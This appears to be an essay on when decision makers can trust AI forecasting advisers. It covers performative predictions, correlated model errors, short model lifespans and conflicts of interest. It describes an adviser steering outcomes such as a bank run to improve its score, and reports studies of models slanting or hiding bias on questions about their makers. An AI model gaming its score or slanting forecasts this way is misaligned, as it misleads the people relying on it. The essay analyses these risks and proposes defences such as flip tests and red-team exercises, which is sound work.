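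*Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), describes Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that reliable economic forecasting was impossible because any authoritative forecast would change the economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that at least one accurate public forecast must exist if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. That condition does not hold for the government that acts only when the forecast is above 50 percent.

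Even when an accurate forecast exists, a forecaster may get a better score by announcing a different one. In the table, 42.5 percent scores slightly better than 40 percent, because announcing the higher figure makes crises rarer and so easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this happens in almost all cases under fairly mild assumptions. The Brier score therefore doesn't reward honesty here as it does in weather forecasting. The distortion in the table is under 4 percentage points, but errors above 5 to 10 percent were common in the paper's simulations.

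Their example of a bank run is more worrying. A newspaper's AI publishes the chance that a bank's customers will rush to withdraw their money, and readers react in a way that would make a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 percent accurate. The forecasts of 10 and 90 percent have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, although the first leaves the bank fairly safe and the second makes a run very likely. By the same formula, announcing that a run is certain would make its probability about 95 percent. This would give an expected score of 0.054, the best available, so an adviser optimizing only for its score would make that announcement and probably cause a run.

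Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this as the difference between learning (predicting existing conditions better) and steering (moving people toward conditions that are easier to predict). A good record can come from either, and calibration doesn't rule out steering. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a forecaster can be calibrated in a demanding sense on outcomes it influences and still have the worst possible expected loss. For example, if an event's probability always equals what the forecaster announces, every forecast is calibrated, but announcing 50 percent gives the worst expected Brier score, 0.25.

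A forecaster's record can improve without the forecaster getting any better. In an experiment reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026), people chose between taking only Box B and taking both Box A and Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an "AI system" had predicted that the person would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. In one version, 201 people played five rounds. No AI was involved, and the prediction was always "only Box B" for some people and always "both" for the rest. The accuracy of these fixed predictions still rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent, mainly because people in the second group kept finding Box B empty and learned to take both.

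*AI for AI for Epistemics*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, gives the main reply to worries about performative forecasts, which affect the outcomes they predict. It argues that people would have to trust AI forecasters a great deal before such forecasts became a serious problem, which leaves time to prepare. This is probably right for most current questions. But it also means that growing trust would itself be a structural break, because an AI adviser could earn an excellent record while few people acted on its forecasts, then lose accuracy once governments did.

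Some markets might reach that point early. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that an AI forecast of recession could discourage investors and so damage the economy. It also warns that people could manipulate AI forecasts by creating biased prediction markets for the systems to learn from.

Oesterheld and colleagues describe two partial remedies. They show that for yes-or-no questions, special scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as we like to an accurate one, provided the forecast's influence is limited. This is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes. They also find that some training methods lead to accurate forecasts because these methods adjust each forecast to the outcomes without rewarding the forecaster for changing those outcomes. Neither remedy ensures that the forecaster chooses the 10 percent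 forecast for the bank over the 90 percent one.

A minister could instead ask privately for two probabilities, one if the government acts and one if it doesn't. In the example with precautions, the adviser could warn of a 60 percent risk without action and a 30 percent risk with strong precautions, and both figures could be correct. But only the forecast for the chosen policy can be scored, and AI forecasters have so far done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

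### What a predecessor's record is worth

Companies often replace AI models within months, so an adviser's record may come mostly from models no longer in use. Suppose a new version's accuracy differs from the old one's by an unpredictable amount with a standard deviation of 0.01 Brier points. Even a perfectly measured record for the old version then leaves that much uncertainty about the new one. If score gaps have a standard deviation of 0.20 across questions, the old record is as informative as 400 independent questions answered by the new version. If the standard deviation between versions is 0.02, the old record is only as informative as 100 questions. Testing the old version on more questions can't raise these limits.

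A predecessor's record is therefore a useful starting point, but the new version's own results should soon outweigh it. How soon depends on the forecast horizon. If a company replaces its model every four months, each version can build a record on questions that close within a month, but none of its six-month forecasts will be scored while it is in use unless the questions resolve early. If AI progress speeds up and companies replace models more often, current models will have records only over shorter horizons.

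The company can reduce this problem by running both versions on the same questions for a while. Suppose each version's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 across questions, and the two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.8. A true gap of 0.02 between their average scores would then equal two standard errors after about 250 shared questions, compared with 1,250 for each version if they answered separate sets. The company could also keep the old version available until the new one has a good enough record, although the old version's knowledge would become more outdated.

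Some of what makes an AI adviser good may carry over to later versions. Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024) points out that early forecasting work can build a record for an organisation as well as for a model. A company that has released five well-calibrated versions probably has sound methods for testing the sixth. People similarly trust a central bank partly because of forecasts that former employees made. But five versions are a small sample, and a company that changes its training methods may produce a sixth version that behaves quite differently.

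Rankings in public tournaments can also change quickly. According to Astral Codex Ten, only two people and two AI systems from the top ten in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup were in the top ten partway through the summer contest. Preseen's system fell from third to fortieth. Each contest has only about fifty questions, so luck could explain most of these changes. Still, the spring ranking would have been little help in choosing an adviser for the summer.

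### Ten advisers and one mistake

A minister might consult ten AI advisers and take the average. If each forecast has an error variance of σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error of N forecasts is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Adding advisers shrinks only the second part. If ρ is 0.6, ten advisers reduce the variance to 0.64σ², about as much as 1.6 independent advisers would. The table shows the equivalent number of independent advisers for other cases.

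| Correlation between errors | 3 advisers | 10 advisers | Unlimited advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Shared errors also make agreement misleading. With ρ at 0.6, the expected variance among the ten forecasts is only 0.4σ². A minister who assumes the advisers are independent will divide this by ten and get 0.04σ² for the variance of the average, when the true figure is 0.64σ². The minister will therefore underestimate the standard error of the average by a factor of four.

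Spiro (2026) measured the correlation of 0.77 in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. The models saw each question and its background but couldn't search for news. Spiro subtracted the outcome from each forecast and found that these errors had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 for the three pairs of models. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the average. He compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

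However, Spiro's measure can make the models look more alike than they are, because every forecaster's error is measured against the same outcome. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters who know nothing give probabilities that scatter independently around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.86, although they share no mistaken beliefs. Averaging the forecasts can't remove the error they share, so the formula still holds, but much of that shared error may be chance that no adviser could have predicted. The comparison with people is fair only if the human figures come from the same measure on similar questions.

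Spiro's data contain better evidence of a shared mistake. All three models overestimated the probability of events by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their combined forecast would have been about 11 points too high, and adding another model with the same tendency wouldn't have helped.

Tests with fixed answers avoid the problem of chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave legal questions to 15 models and found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote provided no way to tell which one.

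*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. If the same is true of forecasting, advisers chosen for their records will tend to make the same mistakes.

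Answering legal questions is different from forecasting, and forecasting systems with different search tools may differ more than their underlying models do. But a structural break could make the systems' errors more alike, because models trained on much the same text will have learned much the same base rates. When a base rate changes, all their forecasts may be wrong in the same direction.

Adding a different kind of adviser can help much more than adding another similar one. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, averaging more AI advisers' forecasts can't reduce the error variance below 0.60σ². If the minister instead averages the ten AI advisers' mean forecast with one from a human panel, the variance falls to 0.42σ², provided the panel is as accurate as the AI mean and their errors have a correlation of 0.3.

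That benefit will shrink if the people on the panel start copying the AI. Spiro looked for this on 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The human forecasts moved toward the models' later forecasts, but no more than their general movement toward the correct answer could explain. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as his estimate, so it provides little reassurance. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled forecasters, and ministers' staff may rely on AI much more.

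### Advisers with a stake in the answer

During a transition caused by AI, the answers to many important questions will help or hurt the companies that make AI advisers. A government might ask an adviser whether AI investment is a bubble, whether a new safety rule would slow the economy, or whether one company is about to become too powerful.

There is evidence that models answer differently when their own makers are involved. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compared models' responses to news stories about their makers and about other companies, and found that some models played down their makers' controversies. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models' estimates, such as the chance of an AI bubble, shifted when the question involved the model's own company. Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest in their reasoning but didn't say whether it had changed the estimate. In many other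 responses, they didn't mention bias.

An ordinary track record would hardly reveal such a bias. Suppose an adviser answers 10,000 scored questions, of which ten affect its maker, and moves an otherwise accurate forecast by 20 percentage points on each of the ten. Its average Brier score would worsen by 0.00004. Scoring those ten questions separately wouldn't help much. The bias would add 0.04 to their average score, but if the amount it adds has a standard deviation of 0.20 across questions, the standard error for ten questions is 0.06.

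Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes "flip tests", which swap the company, ideology or client in otherwise identical questions. These tests can reveal bias before any outcomes are known. If a model gives a 30 percent chance that a product will cause harm when the model's own developer sells it and 40 percent when a rival does, the ten-point gap is evidence of bias. Because real companies differ, testers should use invented details and average over many pairs of companies. AI advisers have an advantage over human ones here, because testers can't ask a person the same question a thousand times with the names changed.

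An AI adviser's record on such tests is evidence of how it behaves on questions that somebody will score. The record is weaker evidence about a rare decision with very high stakes and no later check, because the adviser may never have faced anything similar. Even an honest adviser may do worse on such a decision, since training may have corrected its errors only on scored questions.

In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggests measuring how much damage a bad adviser could do. One team would make an AI give subtly misleading advice about events in the next few months, and researchers would see whether the people receiving it noticed. If those people made terrible forecasts, we should assume that an untrustworthy AI could also mislead us about the longer term. This would test whether users can catch bad advice, which may be easier to establish than whether a particular model is honest.

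Human advisers have interests too. Central banks use forecasts to influence expectations, and companies that sell human forecasts benefit when AI looks weak. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI forecasters have an advantage over prediction markets, where traders may exploit a question's wording to make money. AI systems have no such interest in the user's money, although their makers might. The essay also proposes using markets to check for bias, since a biased AI should lose money to the others. This check works only for questions that resolve soon enough for the winners to be paid.

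### The treaty forecast

Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that he asked two AI forecasters for the probability of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch gave 1 percent and Preseen gave 2.2 percent. Alexander's movement had just put much of its money and effort into achieving such a treaty. He decided that the question was outside the range in which AI forecasters had proved themselves, but admitted that rejecting the first forecast to challenge his worldview was "a bad look".

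Part of his reasoning is sound. The treaty would be unlike earlier ones, and it would depend on how quickly AI improves and how much this frightens governments. AI experts have sometimes predicted AI progress better than superforecasters, as in the 2022 tournament. AI forecasters also gave only a 5 percent chance to a Millennium Prize solution in the year the first ones appeared. An adviser who underestimates AI progress will probably also underestimate how soon governments will feel pressure to control it.

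But only part of the question is about AI progress. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will alarm both governments enough to act, a 20 percent chance that they would then agree on a treaty, and a 50 percent chance that they would accept this kind of verification. Multiplying these gives 1 percent. Someone who thinks the adviser badly underestimates AI progress might raise the first figure to 60 percent, which brings the total to 6 percent. To get to 50 percent, they would also have to reject the adviser's judgment of how rival governments behave, which is closer to the geopolitical questions on which AI forecasters do have records.

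If Alexander would have cited a forecast of 40 percent as good news, his objection to 1 percent is motivated by the answer he wanted. The easiest way to avoid this is to decide, before seeing an adviser's forecasts, which questions it can answer. Somebody who rejects a forecast should also say what they will use instead and what record supports it. If a question is outside the adviser's proven range, that is a reason for more uncertainty in both directions, but it doesn't support any particular higher number.

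The experts' record on AI doesn't justify trusting all their forecasts either, because part of their lead in 2022 may have come from a general tendency to expect change. People who work towards a treaty may similarly expect too much change in diplomacy. Agreement between two AI forecasters adds less support than it seems to, because they may share the same mistake.

Alexander had a better reason to keep supporting the treaty, one that didn't require rejecting the forecasts. A forecast that the treaty has a 1 percent chance of happening doesn't estimate how much his movement's work would change that chance. Raising it from 1 to 3 percent could be worth a great deal if the treaty would prevent a catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues point out more generally that a decision maker can learn little from a probability alone about whether an action would change it. They recommend asking how the forecast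 differs under each policy.

The outcome will probably not settle who was right. The absence of a treaty would favour a forecast of 1 percent over one of 10 percent by a factor of only 1.1 (0.99/0.90). A treaty would favour the higher forecast by a factor of ten, but both forecasters think a treaty is unlikely. Many of the most important questions, such as whether AI will leave people permanently worse off, may not be answered until the decision is irreversible.

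### Limiting trust by subject and horizon

Several proposals would give AI advisers credit only for what they have shown they can do. Finnveden's essay divides forecasts into three horizons. For events in the next few days, developers can generate enormous numbers of questions and train models directly on the outcomes. For events in the next 1 to 12 months, they have less data, but researchers can learn which kinds of reasoning work best. Events more than a year away provide too few outcomes to train on. He suggests using the middle range as a "lab" for methods that could then be applied to longer forecasts.

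Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) proposes that a forecasting tool should warn users when a question is in an area where its record is weak, and that developers should publish where their systems do badly. It also notes that current models often fail to detect when a question is unlike those in their training data. The warning should therefore be based on the tool's scored results rather than the model's confidence.

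Pandemic evidence supports keeping separate records, since the Karlen-pypm model was reliable for deaths but unreliable for cases. But dividing a record also makes it less precise. If 6,000 independent questions were split evenly among ten subjects and three horizons, each category would have 200. At the usual spread of 0.20, only gaps of about 0.03 or more would exceed two standard errors. In practice, the long-horizon categories would be nearly empty, which would accurately reflect how little we know about them.

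New kinds of questions are harder to assign to a category. The treaty forecast could belong under arms control, AI progress or relations between the United States and China, and an adviser might have a good record in only one of these. A cautious rule would be to split the question into parts and trust the adviser on each part only as much as their record in that category supports.

### Past breaks and early indicators

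Testing AI models trained only on text from before a past structural break could show which forecasting methods still work after one. Finnveden proposes training models on text in chronological order, so that researchers could save versions trained on nothing from the last 3, 30 or 300 years. Developers would have to choose this order before an expensive training run, and they don't yet know whether it would make the models weaker. For the longest periods, too little old text may survive, in which case developers would need to add AI-written text. That text could accidentally reveal later events, because the AI that wrote it would have been trained on more recent data.

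He wants the results in a form people can understand, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work. This would help when models are replaced, because a finding about a method can outlast the model used to test it.

However, these tests can't show how the AI's accuracy would change once people acted on its forecasts. In a replay of 2008, nobody at Lehman Brothers or the US Treasury reads them. A good result would also provide little evidence about conflicts of interest, because AI advisers' own technology didn't cause any past break.

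Questions about early indicators can test advisers on outcomes from the current transition. Suppose one adviser gives the treaty a 2 percent chance and another gives it 20 percent. The first puts the chance that the two governments will begin formal talks on inspecting data centres within a year at 10 percent, and the second puts it at 40 percent. The evidence favours the second adviser by a factor of four if the talks begin, and the first by a factor of 1.5 if they don't. The best indicators are the ones that advisers with different long-run views disagree about most.

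An indicator helps only if its link to the final outcome holds. Forethought similarly proposes using accuracy on the parts of a long-run scenario that resolve early to decide how much to trust the rest. In the 2022 tournament, however, participants' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk. Most of those questions weren't chosen to distinguish between the long-run views, so better-chosen questions might be more informative, but nobody has shown this yet.

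A government can also use indicators to decide when to reconsider its plans, without choosing between advisers. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for abandoning the assumption that advanced AI is far away: an AI system completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research. They warn that yearly reviews would be too slow. If the 27-hour time horizon in METR's November 2026 figures keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in less than six months. A government that began its yearly review in January could miss the first trigger until the following winter.

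### Published reasons and independent advisers

Publishing an adviser's reasons lets others check the facts it relies on before the outcome is known. For example, FutureSearch's forecast about colds relied on the claims that more than 200 viruses cause them and that the evidence for cleaning indoor air is weak. A virologist could check both claims in an afternoon. For a question that won't resolve for decades, this may be the only check available.

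But giving good reasons for a forecast doesn't prove that those reasons produced it. In the *Value Leakage* experiments, much of the reasoning didn't mention the influence of the model's own company. Readers can judge whether the published argument is sound, but they need flip tests to see whether something else influenced the forecast. Persuasive reasons could also increase trust in a bad forecast, so researchers should measure whether reading them makes people more accurate.

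An adviser can be independent of anyone who gains from its answer, or its errors can be independent of other advisers' errors. Proposals often combine these two kinds of independence. Sarma and colleagues ask for the first when they recommend that forecasting institutions be separate from the organisations whose futures they predict. Their own report shows how hard this may become, because language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft, while the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

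A public agency with no financial stake in AI could still run its adviser on a commercial model, with that model's errors. Finnveden suggests that groups with different politics could each train their own AI to seek the truth and see whether the answers converge. Convergence would be good evidence against political bias but weaker evidence that the answer is right, because the groups would probably train on much of the same text. Adding people, markets or simple statistical rules may improve accuracy more than adding another language model.

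Independent testing is cheaper than building an independent adviser. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money should concentrate on publicly evaluating other people's tools. It also warns of "trust lock-in", in which an early tool becomes so widely used that better ones can't replace it, especially if it recommends itself. A government can guard against this by continuing to score several rivals, including human forecasters, after it has chosen a favourite. If it stops paying the human panel because the AI has outscored it for two years, it will have no recent record of the human forecasters' accuracy when the AI starts to fail.
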